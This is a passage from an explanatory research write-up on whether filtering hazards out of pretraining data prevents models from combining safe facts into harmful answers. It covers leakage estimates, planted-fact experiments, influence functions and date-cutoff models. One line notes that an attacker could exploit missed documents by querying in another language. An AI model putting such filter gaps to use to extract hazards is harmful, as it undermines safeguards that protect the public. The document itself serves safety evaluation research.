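| Rule for "unsafe" | A label on every outcome | Disputed, and applied by fallible classifiers | Overstates, if the real filter is broad |
| Mentions of each fact | About 1,400 phrasings | Often only a few | Overstates |
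| Facts | All in the corpus, with no pattern | Some missing, many following patterns | Could go either way |
| Model size | 135 million weights | Often thousands of times larger | Understates |
| Successful answer | A correct name | A plan that works | Overstates the risk |

Developers who are unsure what counts as unsafe may remove whole documents or subjects, which leaves a model fewer facts to combine than MedSafetyWorld's narrow filter did. MedSafetyWorld is a closer match for developers who remove only explicit instructions. Disagreement about what counts as unsafe also affects the score, because two evaluators with different rules can count different numbers of harmful answers in the same replies.

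The number of phrasings probably matters more. MedSafetyWorld's models trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. To match that density, Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens would have to contain about 13 million statements of each fact, and hardly any obscure hazard is mentioned that often. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that density is important. Its models memorised the same inserted passages better when the surrounding web text was 100 billion tokens than when it was 500 billion.

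Every answer in MedSafetyWorld follows from the corpus, whereas a real corpus may lack a measurement that the answer depends on. In that respect the experiment overstates unsafe generalisation. But its drug names are unrelated to what the drugs do, so a model can't estimate a missing fact from similar ones, as it sometimes could in real chemistry.

Small models are generally worse at combining what they know. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which larger models relied on training documents more abstractly related to their answers. MedSafetyWorld's models also answered briefly, without the long reasoning that current models can use.

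In MedSafetyWorld, naming one correct drug counts as complete success, although a person would need more than the name to hurt someone.

Nobody knows how large each effect is, so counting the rows marked "overstates" is a poor way to reach an overall conclusion. The difference in model size alone could outweigh the others. The 30.60% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for real models.

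### Spurious successes and spurious failures

Balesni and colleagues warn of two opposite mistakes. In a spurious success, a model seems to have combined facts but has memorised the answer or used a shortcut, such as an association between two names that often appear on the same page. In a spurious failure, the model has the ability but the experiment's artificial conditions hide it.

The study would have ended in a spurious failure if it had tested only pairs of invented facts, because a model without a chain of thought sometimes succeeded when one fact was real. Preliminary checks suggested that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and paraphrasing did not explain the difference.

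Balesni and colleagues also suspect that their training data did too little to push the models towards a general method, because each linking person appeared in only two separate facts and one combined question. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini when both could write out their reasoning. They suggest that this may have come from the way OpenAI's fine-tuning service teaches new facts, in which case this result too would be weak evidence of the model's ability.

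Tests of safe-only corpora can produce both spurious successes and spurious failures. MedSafetyWorld's co-occurrence passages were permitted text, but if they taught the harmful associations directly, part of its success is not evidence of reasoning. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had to answer without reasoning, so their chance-level scores may include spurious failures.

Balesni and colleagues recommend that research on whether people can monitor AI agents test complete tasks instead of relying on two-hop questions. The same advice would suit research on filtering. An evaluator could give a model a harmless task that requires several facts from a removed subject, let it reason and use tools, and see how far it gets.

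### The documents a filter misses

Real corpora add a source of spurious success that MedSafetyWorld avoided, which is residual contamination. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 documents with hazardous information and a filter catches 99.5% of them. The number left is

$$100{,}000 \times (1 - 0.995) = 500.$$

Whether 500 documents are enough to teach a model something dangerous depends first on how many of them state the same fact. For comparison, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks", and mixed short passages about them into real web text. They trained models with 360 million weights and asked them multiple-choice questions with four options.

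Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures to a fact and levelled off near 1,000. In English it went from 34%, for facts the model had never seen, to 96%. A logarithmic curve through those two points gives a rough idea of what happens in between:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 34 + 9.0 \ln(n + 1),$$

where $n$ is the number of exposures and accuracy is a percentage.

| How the 500 documents are spread | Documents per fact | Approximate accuracy |
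|---|---|---|
| All about one fact | 500 | 90% |
| Evenly over 50 facts | 10 | 56% |
| Evenly over 500 facts | 1 | 40% |

On this estimate, a filter that misses only one document in 200 could still leave a model with thorough knowledge of one hazard. If the missed documents covered 500 different hazards, the model would do only slightly better than one with no exposure.

Filters tend to miss documents for a reason, such as unusual vocabulary, so the missed documents may well cluster on the same few subjects. A developer who reports only the overall percentage caught leaves out the most important figure, which is the percentage caught on the subject where the filter does worst.

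### How many exposures does a model need?

The estimate above comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions, which is easier than producing an answer. No single number of exposures separates known facts from unknown ones. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) therefore measures how recall changes with each additional exposure instead of looking for the moment a model learns a fact. In *LMEnt* (2025), models learned some facts they had seen one to ten times and forgot others they had seen more than a thousand times.

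Forgetting helps to explain the variation. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracked the probability a model assigned to newly inserted facts. The probability jumped after each encounter and then fell until the next, so the model learned by accumulating small gains. Wei and colleagues also found that models can forget sensitive text if it stops appearing. A model may therefore retain more knowledge from ten documents near the end of training than from ten near the beginning.

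Corpus size could change the estimate even more. The small models of Gaber and colleagues trained on about 7.2 billion tokens, and Beam's corpus is roughly 3,300 times larger. If only density mattered, 500 documents in Beam's corpus would have the same effect as

$$\frac{500}{3{,}300} \approx 0.15$$

of a document in theirs, which is practically nothing. But Wei and colleagues compared corpora while holding model size fixed, and developers usually train larger models on larger corpora. Larger models may need fewer exposures. A hazardous document can also be much longer than the 20-token passages in the experiment and state its main points several times. For one fact stated in 500 missed documents, anything from almost no knowledge to nearly complete knowledge is consistent with these results.

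A filter may also work better in English than in Arabic. Gaber and colleagues found that when a model was questioned in one of these languages, having seen a fact in the other helped only 0.9% as much as having seen it in the same language. For a larger model, with 7 billion weights, the figure was 5.9%. By those rates, 500 Arabic documents that the filter missed would help the smaller model answer in English about as much as 5 English documents would, and the larger model about as much as 30. An attacker could still get the full benefit of the 500 documents by asking in Arabic.

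### Why a harmful answer doesn't reveal its source

When a model trained on filtered text names the right drug, it may have worked out the answer or learned it from a document that the filter missed. The wording can be identical in both cases. A plausible chain of thought doesn't show which happened either. Balesni and colleagues note that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

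Bayes' rule shows what an evaluator would need to know. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a document stating the answer survived the filter. If one did, the model answers correctly half the time. If none did, it works out the answer 5% of the time. After a correct answer, the probability that a document survived is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 53\%.$$

If the model had a 1% chance of working out the answer, the probability would be 85%, and if it had a 20% chance, the probability would be 22%. The evaluator can't interpret the answer without knowing how often the model derives such answers, which is what the test was supposed to measure.

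A failed answer is just as ambiguous, because the model might lack the facts, fail to combine them, or refuse to reply. Better experiments therefore have to control the source of the facts before training starts.

### Planting invented facts in real text

Researchers can control where a model learns certain facts by inventing them and adding them to an otherwise ordinary corpus. Because the facts are invented, the answer can't also be on a web page that the researchers missed. The model still learns the language and most of its knowledge from real text.

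Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into training corpora. They first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with their insertions, then assigned each passage at random to appear between 0 and 256 times. Random assignment matters because a sentence that appears often on the web may also be simpler or more memorable. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not reduce the models' general abilities.

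Some of their insertions tested whether a model could learn what the text only implied. These were conversations between people with made-up usernames, whose remarks reflected their interests and circumstances. In initial experiments, even small models trained on these conversations indirectly revealed the speakers' characteristics. This harmless example is evidence that models can make the kind of inference that worries developers, and it suggests that they don't need to be very large to do so.

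*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* tested inserted facts at three levels. The probability the model gave the correct text rose most when the test repeated the original wording, less when it used a paraphrase, and least when the model had to combine facts. The rise on tests that required combining facts shows that ordinary pretraining can give a model some ability to combine new facts, but the model can still answer incorrectly despite such a rise.

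In a safety version of the experiment, researchers could put the two facts about ostrel seeds on separate pages of the training data, vary the number of copies, and ask the model about the seeds with and without a chain of thought.

However, Balesni and colleagues' results suggest that a model might fail such a test simply because both facts were invented. A better test would connect an invented plant to a real substance with a harmless effect. For example, the planted pages could say that an invented herb contains caffeine, and the evaluator could ask for a herb that would keep someone awake.

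Cost is the main obstacle, because every change to a pretraining corpus normally requires another training run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes running several independent experiments in one training run. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), a language model with public training data, added 100 fictional events to its corpus, with 15 documents about each. They repeated some of these documents 10, 100 or 1,000 times and kept others out of training, so researchers can test what the model learned beyond the exact wording. Combining experiments only works if they don't affect one another, so Wei and colleagues also trained separate models with one type of insertion each.

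### Measuring what a safe sentence is worth

Planted facts could also put a number on how much safe text contributes to a harmful ability. The method that Gaber and colleagues used to compare languages would work for forward and reverse statements. Researchers would give each invented drug a different number of forward statements, $N_F$, and reverse statements, $N_R$, then fit

$$\text{accuracy on reverse questions} = \alpha + \beta_R N_R + \beta_F N_F.$$

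The ratio $\beta_F / \beta_R$ would measure how many reverse statements one forward statement is worth. If it were 2%, 1,000 permitted warnings would help an attacker as much as 20 forbidden sentences. If it were close to zero, the warnings would be nearly harmless in this respect.

The result would depend on the fitting method. In one condition, Gaber and colleagues translated Arabic word by word before training. With a straight-line fit, a foreign exposure was worth 12.6% of a native one. A logarithmic curve fitted the data better but gave 0.49%. They preferred the straight line because the curve's parameters could compensate for one another, which made its estimate hard to interpret. The two methods mostly ranked the conditions in the same order, so such a ratio is more useful for comparing corpora than for stating an absolute risk.

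### Withholding one direction of a real relation

Invented facts don't connect to the rest of a model's knowledge, which may make them unusually hard for the model to use. Researchers could avoid this by withholding part of a harmless real relation, such as which villages lie on which rivers. They could list 2,000 rivers and the villages on each, then choose 1,000 of the rivers at random and remove every passage that names the river before naming one of its villages. They would leave the other 1,000 rivers alone and train one model on the remaining text.

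The question "Which village is on this river?" now has the same form as a request for a drug that causes a given harm. If the model answered 60% of these questions correctly for rivers whose reverse statements were kept, and 45% for rivers whose reverse statements were removed, the removal would have reduced accuracy by a quarter. With 1,000 rivers in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 percentage points.

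MedSafetyWorld's published scores don't allow this comparison. The researchers would also know what the model had read, unlike in the tests of GPT-4 with celebrities and their parents.

Finding every relevant passage would be difficult because writers use pronouns and alternative names, and a map index can list villages under each river without forming a sentence. The researchers would have to check a sample by hand and estimate how many reverse statements remained. Mistakes would do no harm, so they could publish the full corpus for others to examine.

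### Training at several levels of strictness

Another design varies the filter and keeps the rest of the training the same. If harmful answers come only from documents the filter missed, their rate should approach zero as the filter removes more of those documents. If the rate levels off well above zero, the model may be combining permitted material. In the experiments on images, the rate of unsafe pictures was still 13.6% after four judges had approved every training image.

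The effect of filtering is harder to interpret in text, because a stricter filter also removes permitted facts. Harmful answers could fall because the filter caught more forbidden documents or because the model had fewer safe facts to combine. MedSafetyWorld's wide filter was designed to leave the model with fewer safe facts to combine.

Researchers could test whether a model learned an answer from forbidden documents that the filter missed or inferred it from permitted facts. They would start with the most strictly filtered corpus and add known amounts of material back. One group of models would get 0, 50 or 500 stand-ins for forbidden documents. Another would get no stand-ins, only permitted facts from which a reader could work out the same answers. If the second group answered correctly, missed documents could not be the explanation. The stand-ins would have to concern invented or harmless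 facts, since nobody should add real hazards to a corpus merely to measure their effect.

### Tracing answers to training documents

When a model already exists, researchers can try to find the documents that led to a particular answer. Ruis and colleagues did this for two models made by the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They used influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. For a document $x$, the estimate is

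$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x).$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the answer and $L(x)$ is the model's loss on the document. The symbol $\nabla$ denotes how each quantity changes with the weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the overall training loss. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

The researchers ranked 5 million documents for 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions about simple arithmetic, the slope of a line or a linear equation.

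| What the highest-ranked documents contained | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a factual question, in the top 500 | 55% of questions | 30% |
| Answer to a reasoning question, in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Method for finding a slope, in the top 100 | 16 of 20 questions | 20 of 20 |

For factual questions, the models relied on documents that stated the answer. For reasoning questions, they relied more on documents that demonstrated the method, such as a short program for calculating a slope. The same documents tended to influence answers to questions of the same type with different numbers. This fits the idea that a model can learn an operation from harmless examples and apply it to facts from elsewhere.

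Answering these questions is still quite different from working out a harm, because they were simple mathematics questions and the prompt supplied the numbers. The models did not have to recall a dangerous fact before applying the method.

The rankings also covered only about 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data, so the answers might have come from rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to many of the arithmetic steps and those answers had little influence. Similar-looking questions that required no reasoning mostly lacked the shared pattern. But the method relies on several approximations and ignores the effect of later fine-tuning.

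Sampling would be a worse problem for tracing dangerous answers. A sample of 2.5 billion tokens would cover about one part in 9,500 of Beam's corpus, so if 500 hazardous documents had survived the filter, the chance of including at least one would be about 5%. Ranking the whole corpus instead of a sample takes about as much computation as pretraining, even for a single question.

A developer could instead search the full corpus for documents that might state the answer and calculate the influence of only those. The search would have to cover several languages, because Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to factual questions in Spanish or Portuguese. Finding nothing would be evidence that the model had derived the answer, though the search could have missed a paraphrase.

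### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Models trained only on old text, such as Talkie, allow a cleaner test because dates offer a clearer rule than safety does. Few people would dispute whether a discovery came after 1930, and the correct answer is known from later history.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. They tested whether models trained on such text could learn to write Python, a modern programming language, from a few examples in the prompt. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that shifted letters forward by five places, and Talkie wrote the function that reversed the shift by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

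That is a real use of an operation in a new setting, though a very simple one. The models trained on old text improved slowly with size and remained far behind those trained on the modern web.

If a model trained only on old text failed to make a later discovery, the failure would be hard to interpret, because old text is poor training material. Levine and colleagues found that training on text scanned with conventional software was only 30% as efficient as training on text transcribed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They therefore trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. Comparing the two models helps to show whether a failure comes from missing knowledge or from a generally weaker model.

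Successes are also open to doubt. Talkie had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, and an earlier version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, although Levine and colleagues call these models free of contamination "by construction". Modern introductions to old books and incorrectly dated texts can both add later knowledge to the training data.

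*A Language Model from 1913* traces two such leaks to library records. The model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The records sometimes gave the year a journal began instead of the year of a particular volume, so later volumes passed the date filter. A safety filter that relied on a website's general description could let unsafe pages through in the same way.

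A low leakage score can also mislead. TimeCapsuleLLM, a model trained on text from 1800 to 1875, correctly recalled none of the later events in the test. But by the strict standard it also recalled none of the earlier ones, so the result is almost no evidence of whether its corpus was clean. Talkie recalled 34.5% of earlier events, which makes its low leakage rate more informative.

A later cutoff would provide better text and more closely match the problem of safe facts with dangerous consequences. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1986, when Don Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's disease, and ask it what might help people with the disease. They would have to compare how often it suggested fish oil for Raynaud's and for unrelated illnesses, because a model that recommends fish oil for everything would also get this answer right.
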